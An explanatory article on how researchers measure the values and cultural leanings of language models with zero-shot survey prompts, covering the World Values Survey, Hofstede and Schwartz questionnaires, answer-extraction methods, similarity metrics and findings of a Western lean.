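# Measuring the Values and Cultural Leanings of Language Models with Zero-Shot Prompts

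## What does it mean to ask a language model for its values without examples?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly assigning a probability to each possible next word or word fragment and picking one. People all over the world now ask these models questions, and researchers want to know whether the answers lean toward the values of particular societies. The most common method, taken from opinion research, is to ask the model a survey question that people in many countries have already answered and compare its answer with theirs. The prompt (the text that the model receives) is usually zero-shot, meaning that it contains the question but no answered examples. In many studies, researchers interpret the answer as the model's own values or cultural leaning.

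### How a model comes to answer at all

Developers train these models in two stages. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) explains both for the company's Claude models. During pretraining, the model learns from a vast amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next. A model with only this training, called a base model, continues a survey question as a web page or book might, perhaps with an answer or the next question. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The model writes several responses to a prompt, human reviewers judge them on qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and further training makes the preferred kind of response more likely.

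Post-training comes in several forms, and Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, compare three of them. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a target response for each prompt and trains it to reproduce that response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first builds a reward model, a scoring program that learns from people's preferences between responses, and then trains the language model to earn high scores without straying too far from the base model. Direct preference optimization uses the same kind of preference data and skips the reward model. For RLHF and direct preference optimization the mathematical ideal is

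π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here π_base(y | x) is the base model's probability for response y after prompt x, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly training favors high-reward responses. With β at 3, if one response earns one point more than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by about 20. An assistant's answer to a question about religion therefore reflects both the text it learned from and the preferences it was later trained on, and separating the two requires comparing base models with their post-trained versions.

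### The same question with and without examples

A "shot" is an answered example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's model GPT-3, classified prompts by how many examples they contained. A zero-shot prompt had only an instruction, a one-shot prompt had one example, and a few-shot prompt had as many as would fit in the model's context window, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a test of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent with zero-shot prompts and 71.2 percent with few-shot prompts. "Few-shot" now usually has a looser meaning, a prompt with several examples, as in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025).

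The examples give the model a pattern to continue, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, but do not retrain it. The paper also observes that RLHF particularly improves a model's ability to cope without examples. This is awkward for survey research because the bare question works best on the models whose answers post-training has already shaped.

One item from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, concerns religion. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, put it to models in a zero-shot prompt much like this one:

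> How important is religion in your life? Choose one answer: very important (1), rather important (2), not very important (3) or not at all important (4). Reply with the number only.

A few-shot version could run:

> On a scale from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important), how important are friends in your life? Answer: 1. How important is politics in your life? Answer: 3. How important is leisure time in your life? Answer: 2. How important is religion in your life? Answer:

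Trivia questions have correct answers, so examples of them teach the format and the task. Questions about values have no correct answers, so whoever writes the examples has to choose the answers, and choices such as scoring friends 1 and politics 3 already describe a particular kind of person. Abels and colleagues use this in one experiment, giving the model a real respondent's answers as examples so that it will answer as that respondent would. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) likewise treats a completed questionnaire in the prompt as "implicit value information". Anyone who wants to measure the model's own leaning has good reason to leave such answers out.

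### The human questionnaires

Researchers most often compare models' answers with human answers from the World Values Survey (WVS). The survey began in 1981 and has since covered over 120 countries with almost 90 percent of the world's population, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. Interviewers from local organizations question people face to face, using a core questionnaire in the local language, and aim for random samples where possible, according to the WVS brochure *Values Change the World*. The seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, has about 95,000 valid respondents. An eighth wave began in January 2024.

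The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed these data into a map with two axes. One runs from traditional values (religion, deference to authority, national pride, disapproval of divorce and abortion) to secular-rational values, which reverse those preferences. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, political participation and quality of life. The brochure credits the two axes with more than 70 percent of the variation between countries on key variables. Ten items, which the document *Inglehart's values* lists, fix a country's position:

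| Axis | Items |
|---|---|
| Traditional versus secular-rational | importance of God; whether abortion is justifiable; national pride; whether greater respect for authority would be good; qualities that children should learn at home |
| Survival versus self-expression | happiness; signing petitions; whether homosexuality is justifiable; trust in other people; priorities for the country, such as order and stable prices or free speech and a say in government |

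World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes humanity's drift toward the secular and self-expressive corner of the map as an "emancipatory moral progression". That is a value judgment, and the map's coordinates do not depend on it. A model placed in that corner gives answers like those of certain populations, but its position does not show whether the answers are good.

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, took a different route. In the 1970s Hofstede derived four dimensions of culture, mostly from a study of IBM staff, by looking for groups of questions on which country averages rose and fell together. Work with Michael Bond added a fifth dimension in the 1980s, and Michael Minkov later found a sixth in WVS data, as an online exhibition about Geert Hofstede recounts. The Hofstede dimensions are:

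- individualism, how far people feel independent instead of part of larger wholes
- power distance, how far the less powerful accept that power is unequal
- masculinity, how far a society endorses toughness and open competition
- uncertainty avoidance, how uneasy people are with the unknown
- long-term orientation, how far people see the world as changing and prepare for the future
- indulgence, how freely people follow their impulses

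The Values Survey Module (VSM) is the questionnaire for Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. Scores on the dimensions run roughly from 0 to 100, and Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* warns that the numbers "do not really 'mean' anything" apart from the worldwide pattern. Because Hofstede worked from country averages, a VSM score places one country relative to others. A model that fills in the questionnaire is one respondent at most, and it is unclear what its score should be compared with.

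The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, measures the values of individuals. Schwartz's theory arranges ten basic values, among them security, tradition, benevolence, power and self-direction, in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The PVQ describes someone in a sentence or two and asks how similar that person is to the respondent, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", rather than asking people to rate abstract words. For example, "It is important to her to have a good time" represents hedonism. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, reasons that people who have never put their values into words can still recognize them by comparing themselves with somebody else. When a language model answers, it is much less clear what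 "me" refers to.

### Fill-in-the-blank probes in 13 languages

In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) report being the first to apply such questionnaires to language models. They tested mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, which predate chat assistants and were trained to guess missing words in text from about a hundred languages. The researchers therefore turned survey items into sentences with a gap. Hofstede's item on time for personal or home life became a statement that having enough of it is ____, and the score was the log-probability of "important" minus that of "unimportant". A model that gave the two words probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 would score about 1.1.

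The team did this for the 24 questions of Hofstede's survey and for most of the WVS. They machine-translated the probes into 13 languages that are each spoken mainly in one country, such as Greek, Urdu, Korean and Vietnamese. They excluded English because it is spoken in too many countries.

The models' scores varied with the language of the prompt. On the WVS items, mBERT's scores differed significantly for 40 of the 78 possible pairs of countries, and the results for the other two models were similar. But when Arora and colleagues ranked the countries by model score and by survey score, the rankings were not significantly correlated for either survey. The models did not agree well with each other either, even mBERT and XLM, which were both trained on Wikipedia. Arora and colleagues suggest several reasons why the scores may not match the surveys, including that a small and unrepresentative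 group of editors writes each Wikipedia and that people express themselves differently online than in surveys.

With only 13 countries, the test could have missed a modest resemblance. A correlation had to reach about 0.57 to count as significant, and the highest correlation with the WVS was 0.50, for mBERT on questions about science. But the correlations range from −0.44 to 0.50, which is roughly what chance would produce. These were also base models, and the word they put in a gap showed only which word was likelier in Greek or Urdu prose. Answers from an assistant that can follow instructions are harder to interpret.

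### Default, knowledge and steerability

Suppose an assistant answers the religion question with a 4, "not at all important". The meaning of that 4 depends on the prompt. If the prompt named no culture, persona or point of view, the 4 reflects the model's default leaning. If the prompt asked what a typical Swede would say, the 4 is a claim about Sweden and tests the model's knowledge. If the prompt told the model to speak as a convinced atheist, the 4 reflects steerability, which is how faithfully a model expresses a perspective when told to.

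A model's default answers can fail to reflect much of what it has learned about different cultures. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to identify which of 22 countries a statement about culture came from. The classifier scored 53.2 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for chance. Yet when prompts didn't specify a culture, 60 percent of the model's responses aligned most closely with the United States or the United Kingdom.

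Dierking and colleagues separated default and steerability experimentally. They trained models to favour one side of a value dimension, such as individualism over collectivism, in everyday dilemmas with two options. The trained side became the default. As training went on, the models also lost the ability to argue the other side on request, and mostly they could no longer identify which option expressed it. The team then gave one of the models, Llama-3.1, a little extra training only in recognizing which option matched which view. Steerability on new questions rose from near zero to over 90 percent, while the default largely stayed where it was. A lopsided default therefore doesn't prove that a model cannot express other views. Steerability seems more closely tied to knowing which option expresses which view than to the default, though the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording,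 which may explain some of the recovery.

The distinction also matters for how studies word their prompts. Abels and colleagues use "You are a helpful assistant" for their default condition, and in other conditions tell the model to answer as a typical human or as a person from a named country. The typical-human prompt calls for an estimate of how people in general would answer, although it sounds neutral. A poor estimate may mean that the model lacks accurate information about people or that the instruction failed to shift its default answers.

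### Is the bare question neutral?

A zero-shot prompt is meant to reveal a model's default values by leaving out examples and personas, which bring values of their own. Any leaning that remains ought to come from the model. Dierking and colleagues accordingly define default behaviour as the response to a "neutrally framed prompt", one with no perspective and no earlier conversation. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) supply a theory that fits this practice. They define a model's values as a latent and stable preference structure, and they treat each answer as the joint product of the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the prompt, and any reasoning before the answer. On this view, a prompt with as little in it as possible makes the influence of the weights easier to see.

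But a prompt without examples still contains instructions and assumptions. In the default condition of Abels and colleagues, the prompt describes the model as a helpful assistant and requires a single number on a four-point scale with no midpoint, which forces a choice. Some items behind the Inglehart-Welzel map also presuppose a human life, such as how proud respondents are of their nationality, how happy they are, and whether they have signed a petition. To answer these, a model has to take up some respondent's position, and the prompt does not specify whose. Post-training also interferes. According to *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), direct survey questions often draw neutral or safety-aligned answers, which may reflect a model's training in caution more than its leaning on religion or family.

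Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), takes this doubt furthest, arguing that a prompt helps create the answer and that the model holds no fixed answer for a neutral question to reveal. Part of the evidence dates from May 2022, when Google's LaMDA gave divergent answers to nearly identical questions about family, depending on whether they contained "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Johnson reports that PaLM, another Google model from that year, was similarly sensitive to wording on the importance of religion. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites a 2025 test on WVS items that also found significant sensitivity to phrasing in newer models.

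Zhang and colleagues accept that answers vary but draw the opposite conclusion. They gave each of 106 models 150,000 queries across 625 scenarios, and report that the answers scatter around a stable centre, which they identify with the model's values. Johnson could accept that the centre is stable, because an average over 625 scenarios can be very steady and still depend on which scenarios were included. Johnson's position would be weaker if sets of prompts designed in quite different ways, all equally bare, produced the same centre.

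## How are a model's answers turned into a cultural profile?

Even a neutral prompt yields only a digit or a few sentences. To turn such answers into a claim like "this model resembles Canada more than Egypt", researchers have to choose questions, word the prompt, extract an answer, handle refusals, put the answers on a common scale and compare them with a population's. Teams differ at every step, and some choices shift the result by more than the distance between two countries.

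### Choosing questions and writing the prompt

Survey questionnaires contain many items that make little sense for a model. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) kept 144 questions from the seventh wave of the WVS, dropping those that depend on personal experience or have factual answers. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Jindřich Libovický removed items on income, health and personal experience and kept 143. Libovický also made the remaining questions less personal so that models would refuse less often, for instance by asking about "human life" instead of "your life". The models therefore answered a slightly different question from the human respondents, since someone can find religion unimportant in their own life and still think it important in human life generally.

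Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, avoided the WVS because its questions and published results were probably in the models' training data. They instead used 47 questions from the European Social Survey, which 50,116 people in 30 countries answered in 2023 and 2024. They scored each respondent's similarity to each model, then tried to predict that score from the respondent's country or social characteristics. On the broad set of questions, country predicted the score about as well as 15 social characteristics combined, such as education, income and religion. On the 21 questions from the Portrait Values Questionnaire alone, country mattered much less for most models. How closely a model's profile appears tied to country therefore depends partly on whether the questionnaire asks about current issues or abstract values.

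The prompts are usually short. Wightman and colleagues gave the survey question, asked for a whole number on the scale and explained what the two ends meant. Libovický put the whole questionnaire to the model in a single conversation, so every prompt after the first included the model's earlier answers and was not zero-shot on a strict definition.

### Four ways of reading an answer

A model's answer to a questionnaire can take several forms, and *QSTN* (2025), a software toolkit for giving questionnaires to models, supports a range of them.

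| Method | What the researcher records | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | how likely each answer label is as the first token of the reply | the written reply may choose another option or refuse |
| Repeated sampling | how often each answer comes up when the same prompt runs many times | a stable result can take a hundred runs or more |
| Stated distribution | the percentages that the model writes down for the options | the model may be describing people |
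| Coded text | a free answer, which a person or program later matches to an option or rates | the coder adds errors and leanings of its own |

First-token probabilities take little compute to collect, because one run gives a probability for every option. Suppose a model's reply has a 3 percent chance of starting with "A", a 1 percent chance of starting with "B" and a 70 percent chance of starting with "Sure". Researchers who look only at the labels A and B rescale their probabilities to 75 percent and 25 percent. But the reply has only a 4 percent chance of starting with either label, and a reply that starts with "Sure" can go on to choose B.

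Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's likeliest first label differs from the option it chooses in its written reply. They asked six assistants 414 questions on public issues from American surveys, ten times each with the options in a different order. They trained a classifier on hand-labelled examples to identify the option chosen in each written reply, and it was right 99 percent of the time. The label and the written choice differed in up to 66.2 percent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and in as few as 13.3 percent for the largest. Refusals explained part of the gap, since the smallest model declined to answer as many as 51.4 percent of the questions, but a good deal of mismatch remained when refusals were excluded.

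Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch between their first tokens and written answers in five of the six, but did not eliminate it. Showing them a sample of the format that ended in "Answer: C" increased the mismatch for most. With that sample, the largest Llama 2 had C as its most likely first label about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent under the single-letter instruction. Written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the options were reordered, in five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024) confirmed this with more kinds of changes to the questions. The two methods were equally robust only for a Mistral model whose first tokens and written answers already agreed.

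Those models are now old, and the mismatch is not always so large. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) had models rate general statements such as "tigers have stripes" and compared each written rating with the answer the model gave the highest probability. Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable answer for 95 to 99 percent of items, depending on the question, while OLMo did so for as few as 58 percent. Part of the difference arises because a number between 0 and 100 can take several tokens, and the most likely first token may not begin the most likely number. Anyone who relies on probabilities has to check them against each model's written answers.

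Repeated sampling avoids the problem by using only the text the model writes. A program can generate text by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, or by sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. With sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers, and their frequencies form a distribution. Wightman and colleagues asked ten commercial models each question 20 times and kept the majority answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77 percent of the questions, while DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15 percent. When the team drew new sets of answers at random from those they had collected, DeepSeek V4's majority answer changed at least once on 23 of 45 questions, so a single reply from that model is weak evidence of its usual answer.

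Researchers can also ask the model directly for percentages. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) began by telling a model how biased a coin was and asking it to simulate a flip. The probabilities of "H" and "T" as next tokens were far from the stated bias, but the model came close when it wrote out 30 flips or gave the percentages.

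They then asked models to estimate how groups such as Democrats or men answer survey questions, and measured the error by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions. GPT-4's error was 0.229 with stated percentages, 0.278 with 30 written samples and 0.550 with token probabilities. The token probabilities did worse than giving every option the same probability, which produced an error of 0.363. They were concentrated on one or two options, as people's answers rarely are.

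Later studies mostly support this. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods over 32 million simulated answers to political surveys in the United States and Germany. Distributions that the models stated directly matched subgroups of the population best, while methods based on token probabilities often did worse and were also unstable. When the team relabelled the options or reversed their order, agreement between the larger models' answers was 0.27 for first-token probabilities and 0.74 when the software forced the model to write one valid option, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models come closer to human distributions when they state them than when researchers sample repeatedly, though models built specifically to imitate human behaviour tend to show the reverse.

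All of this evidence is about how well models imitate people. Ahnert and colleagues say that they want to simulate people, not evaluate the model. If a prompt asks for percentages without naming a group, the model's answer may well be an estimate of how people in general would respond, which reflects its knowledge rather than a default leaning. Liu and colleagues nevertheless treat such percentages as the model's own distribution of opinions, and they chose the method because it had matched people best. They also put five examples in each prompt to fix the output format, so even their default condition is few-shot. A method that brings a model's answers closer to people's does not necessarily measure the model better. If a model writes "not at all important" every time, its default profile should show 100 percent on that option, even if no country answers that way.

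Coding a model's free-text replies is the method closest to ordinary use, but it requires a second judgment about what each reply expresses. Matching a reply to a survey option is fairly easy, as Wang and colleagues' classifier shows, but rating the values in a piece of advice is harder. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) collected 840 replies to requests for advice and had two other language models rate how individualist or collectivist each reply was, from 1 to 5. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.575, so one accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. The models also rated other dimensions, such as deference to authority, but one model put almost every reply near the middle, and the study left those ratings out.

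### When the model declines

Refusals vary by model and topic. In the tests by Wightman and colleagues, the share of refusals and unusable answers ranged from 0.8 percent for Mistral Large to 20.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. The perspective that a prompt assigns can also change these rates. The team dropped eight questions that at least one model had refused all 20 times. Most were about controversial topics or particular institutions, including one that asks respondents to place themselves between left and right. Dropping these questions makes the comparison fair between models, but it leaves out some of the subjects on which people disagree most. It also changes the scores. GPT-5.5's overall similarity to the respondents was 0.607 on all the questions it answered and 0.581 on the questions kept for the comparison.

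When a questionnaire is short, a single refusal can prevent a model from being profiled. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to place 12 models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which requires answers to all ten questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the prompt. AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Neither model received a position on the map. Substituting a middle value for the missing answers would have given them positions, but Nguyen and Ahmad reject this as "false stability".

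An earlier version of the prompt asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT sometimes refused to say how important God is. With that wording, the item was the least reliable of the ten across the models. After the original wording was restored, it moved to the middle of the ranking, and abortion became the least reliable item.

### Placing a model on the cultural map

The map starts from human data. Nguyen and Ahmad took the average answers of 88 countries to the ten items and standardized them, so that a ten-point question would not outweigh a four-point one. Principal component analysis then found the two weighted sums of the ten items, PC1 and PC2, that capture the most variation between countries. A last step stretches and shifts these sums to fit the published map:

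x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38  y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

A higher x means stronger self-expression values, and a higher y means more secular-rational values. The same calculation is applied to a model's ten answers as to a country's ten averages. The prompts described the model as a human being, in some versions an average or typical one, so the resulting positions don't quite reflect the model's default leanings.

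Some models land at positions on the map that a country could not easily reach. Qwen2.5-3B scored y = 3.96, above the top edge of the plotted map, and GPT-4o-mini scored x = 6.05. This is probably because a country's score averages the answers of people who disagree, whereas a model can give the same extreme answer every time. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two other models always chose 10 out of 10 when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, an average that a country could reach only if every respondent said 10.

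A single point on the map also hides how much a model's answers vary. To calculate a noise-to-signal ratio, Nguyen and Ahmad add a model's spread over repeated runs to its spread over the 30 prompts, then divide the total by the spread between the models' average answers. If the ratio is above 1, the noise is larger than the differences the map is supposed to show. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that they could test. If it is below 1, the answers are steady enough to compare, but they may still have nothing to do with culture.

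### Scoring the resemblance

Instead of drawing a map, many studies calculate how close a model's answers are to those of a population. Three measures are common.

*Mean squared difference* (MSD) puts all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, squares the gap between the model's average answer and the population's on each question, and averages these squares over all questions. An MSD of zero means the two averages match on every question.

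*KL divergence* compares whole distributions. If M(k) is the share of the model's answers that fall on option k, and H(k) is the human share, then

KL(M‖H) = Σ M(k) · ln[M(k) / H(k)]

Zero again means a perfect match, and there is no upper limit. The result depends on which distribution comes first. The measure also ignores the order of the options, so a model that picks "rather important" where everyone else picks "very important" scores as badly as one that picks "not at all important".

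The *Wasserstein distance* (WD) does respect the order. Imagine each distribution as heaps of earth on the positions 1 to N, where N is the number of options. WD is the least work that turns one set of heaps into the other, counting the amount of earth times the number of steps it moves. The largest possible value is N − 1, when everything has to travel from one end to the other, and so

score = 1 − WD / (N − 1)

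runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical distributions. Researchers average it over the questions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced this score for comparing models with American survey respondents, and *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "the standard metric in the field".

Suppose that 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of people choose options 1 to 4, and a model always chooses option 2. To match the model, 40 percent of the human answers must move up one option, 20 percent down one and 10 percent down two. The distance is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the score is 1 − 0.8/3 = 0.73. The table also includes a model whose answers mirror the human ones and a model that answers at random.

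| Model's answers (%) | 1 − WD/(N − 1) | MSD | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| 10 / 20 / 30 / 40 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The model that always says 2 gets a perfect score by MSD, because the human average happens to be exactly 2, but it is the worst of the three by KL divergence. The model that answers at random gets the best Wasserstein score, even though its answers express no view. Even the model that leans the opposite way gets two thirds of the maximum. The lowest possible score on this question is 0.33, which a model would get by always choosing option 4. A model that spreads its answers out or keeps to the middle scores fairly well against almost any divided population. This matters a great deal for base models, because their survey answers can be close to random.

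A score therefore means little without a baseline. In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 averaged 0.8621 across countries, and DeepSeek-R1 ranged from 0.7855 for Egypt to 0.8972 for the United States. The random model in the example scored 0.83, which falls within that range, though its score on the 144 real questions would differ. Liu and colleagues used the average distribution of human answers as their baseline. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.8948 for Chile, one of its best results, but the average human distribution was even closer to Chileans' answers, so the high score does not show that the model resembles Chileans in particular.

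Wightman and colleagues tried another baseline, a hypothetical model that always picks the middle of the scale. Some groups were closer to it than others because they give less extreme answers. Mistral Large, which tends toward the middle, had the second-highest similarity of the ten models. They conclude that a tendency toward middle answers does not explain their main findings, though it may contribute to some.

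Scores from different studies are not comparable either. Wightman and colleagues score GPT-5.5 at 0.581 by comparing one majority answer with each individual respondent, a measure on which no model can reach 1 unless all the respondents agree. They also found that a model's overall score changed when they resampled its answers, while the differences between groups of respondents stayed stable. Findings about which groups a model is closer to are therefore more reliable than its overall score.

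### One questionnaire, four setups

Libovický tested how far the setup alone can change the result. The four models, all small assistants from 2023 and 2024, answered the 143 questions in English, German and Czech. They gave either a number only or a justification followed by a number, and the program used either greedy decoding or sampling. Libovický then compared the answers with WVS data from six countries. For English prompts and American respondents, the mean squared differences were:

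| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

For comparison, the distance between the United States and Britain is 0.009, and between the United States and Iran it is 0.046. Mistral's distance from American answers ranges from 0.022, about the same as between Germany and Czechia, to 0.188, about four times the distance between the United States and Iran. The nearest country also changes, even with the same weights, questions and language. When Mistral reasoned first, its sampled answers were closest to the United States and its greedy answers were closest to China.

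Greedy decoding gave the larger distance in all eight comparisons. This may be partly because a greedy answer is a single whole number, while national averages usually fall between the ends of the scale. Averaging many sampled answers also moves the model's score away from the ends, which can shorten the distance even if no single set of replies resembles a typical person's.

KL divergence did not always move in the same direction as the mean squared difference. When Llama 3 answered with numbers only, sampling lowered the mean squared difference from 0.098 to 0.073 but raised the KL divergence from 1.71 to 2.99. Across all setups, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.465. The mean squared difference stabilized after about 100 samples and KL divergence after several hundred, whereas most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

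Libovický recommends having the model reason before it answers, taking at least 100 samples and using more than one metric. The case for sampling is strong, but reasoning first has weaker support. It more than doubled EuroLLM's distance under sampling, from 0.059 to 0.125, and Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent benefit from it when models imitated voters. Libovický's better argument for it is that people who use chat assistants usually get explanations rather than bare numbers, which is a reason to measure the model this way even where the match with people gets worse.

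### Do the answers fit together as people's do?

All the measures so far treat each question separately, but people's opinions on different questions are related. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model could match the national average on both questions without reproducing the link between them.

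Libovický's self-correlation distance measures how differently models and people link their answers to different questions. It compares two tables of correlations between every pair of questions, one calculated across human respondents and the other across repeated runs of the model. The distance between the six countries ranges from 0.64 to 0.95, while the distance between the models and American respondents ranged from 1.17 to 2.13. No model's pattern of correlations matched that of any of the human populations.

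Mistral with reasoning and sampling, the setup with the best average match, had a self-correlation distance of 1.62. The same model giving numbers only had a worse average match (0.041) but the lowest self-correlation distance of all, 1.17. The mismatch in the first case came mainly from correlations that were too strong, with an overall strength of 2.80 compared with 1.66 for Americans. You could therefore predict Mistral's other answers from one answer far better than you could a person's. Real respondents combine views that do not follow from a single outlook much more than the model's runs did. Llama 3 with the same setup was further from the American averages (0.059), but its correlations were about as strong as people's, at 1.70. Its distance was still 1.29 because its correlations linked different questions than people's did.

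Asking the questions in a single conversation may have added to this, because a permissive or strict first answer can influence the later ones, and that alone would make the answers correlate across runs. The comparison also treats each run of a model as one respondent. But two runs of Mistral differ only in which tokens were sampled, whereas Americans differ in age, income, faith and upbringing.

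## Which cultural leaning do models show when no culture is named?

When a prompt names no culture, most assistants answer more like people in rich Western countries than like people elsewhere. Researchers have reported this since 2023, with several questionnaires and dozens of models, but it is less clear what the resemblance consists of. A model might give the same answers as Western majorities on disputed subjects. It might choose answers near the middle of every scale, which would place it near countries whose people do the same. Or its answers might match no population, and Western countries might only be the nearest.

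One of the first large measurements was Anthropic's *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen et al., 2023). The researchers gave one Anthropic assistant 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes and 353 from the WVS. They compared the probability it gave each option with the share of people in each country who had chosen that option. The assistant's answers were most similar to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of its pretraining text was in English, and most of the people who had rated its replies were North Americans.

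On some questions, the model's answers were far from those of even the closest countries. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of Americans, 48.67 percent of Turks and 83.08 percent of Russians chose the economy. Americans were the closest of these three populations to the model, but still about 40 points away.

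### Five GPT models on the cultural map

In the widely cited *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on the Inglehart-Welzel map: GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2024.

The team built the map from 393,536 people's answers, which the WVS and the European Values Study collected between 2005 and 2022. To place a model, the team took much the same steps as Nguyen and Ahmad did later, beginning by standardizing its answer to each item:

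z = (a − m) / s

where a is the model's answer, m is the average human answer and s is the standard deviation of the human answers. Suppose people rate the importance of God at 7 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A model that answers 1 then gets −2.

The two axes capture 39 percent of the variation between individuals and, according to the WVS brochure, more than 70 percent of the variation between countries. They therefore distinguish countries much better than individuals, and a model that fills in a questionnaire is more like an individual.

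Each prompt began by describing a respondent, for example "You are an average human being". Because small changes in wording can change the answer, the team wrote ten versions, using phrases such as "typical person", "individual" and "world citizen", and averaged the ten positions. They set the models to favor the most likely answer, so repeating the same prompt would have added little. They tested GPT-3 with only the first version because OpenAI withdrew the model before they could try the others.

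All five models were close to Protestant Europe and the English-speaking countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20 map units away), GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands (0.21), GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden (0.24) and GPT-4 to Australia (0.86). These four were all farthest from Jordan (4.10 to 5.14). All five models leaned toward self-expression values to a similar degree. They differed more on the traditional-secular axis, with no trend from older to newer releases.

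Tao and colleagues treat these positions as the models' defaults, although they prompted the models to give an average human's answers. The answers were poor estimates of what an average human would say. Nguyen and Ahmad used nearly the same prompts in 2026 and made a version of the map on which the average country sits at (0.38, −0.01) by construction. The ten models they could place averaged (2.97, 0.59), far toward the self-expression side.

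Tao and colleagues also tried cultural prompts, which told the model it was an average human being born and living in a particular country. They did this for all 107 countries and territories on their map and measured how far each answer fell from the country's real position.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
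| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Naming the country in the prompt helped on average, and in some cases by a lot. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distance from Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. A detailed picture of Finnish values can't easily explain why GPT-4o's default answers are so close to Finland's, because its answers moved away when the prompt told it to answer as a Finn. Finland seems simply to be the country nearest to the model's default answers.

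### Newer models and models made in China

The direction of the lean has held up better than the models' exact positions. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell in the self-expression half of the map, including three Qwen models from Alibaba and Yi-6B, another Chinese model. Their self-expression scores ranged widely, from 0.88 for Google's Gemma2-2B and 1.28 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 3.66 for GPT-4o and 6.05 for GPT-4o-mini. The models had no common leaning on the traditional-secular axis, where scores ran from −1.72 to 3.96. A friendly or combative tone in the prompt could move a model by up to 2.4 units, which is as far apart as many countries are on the map.

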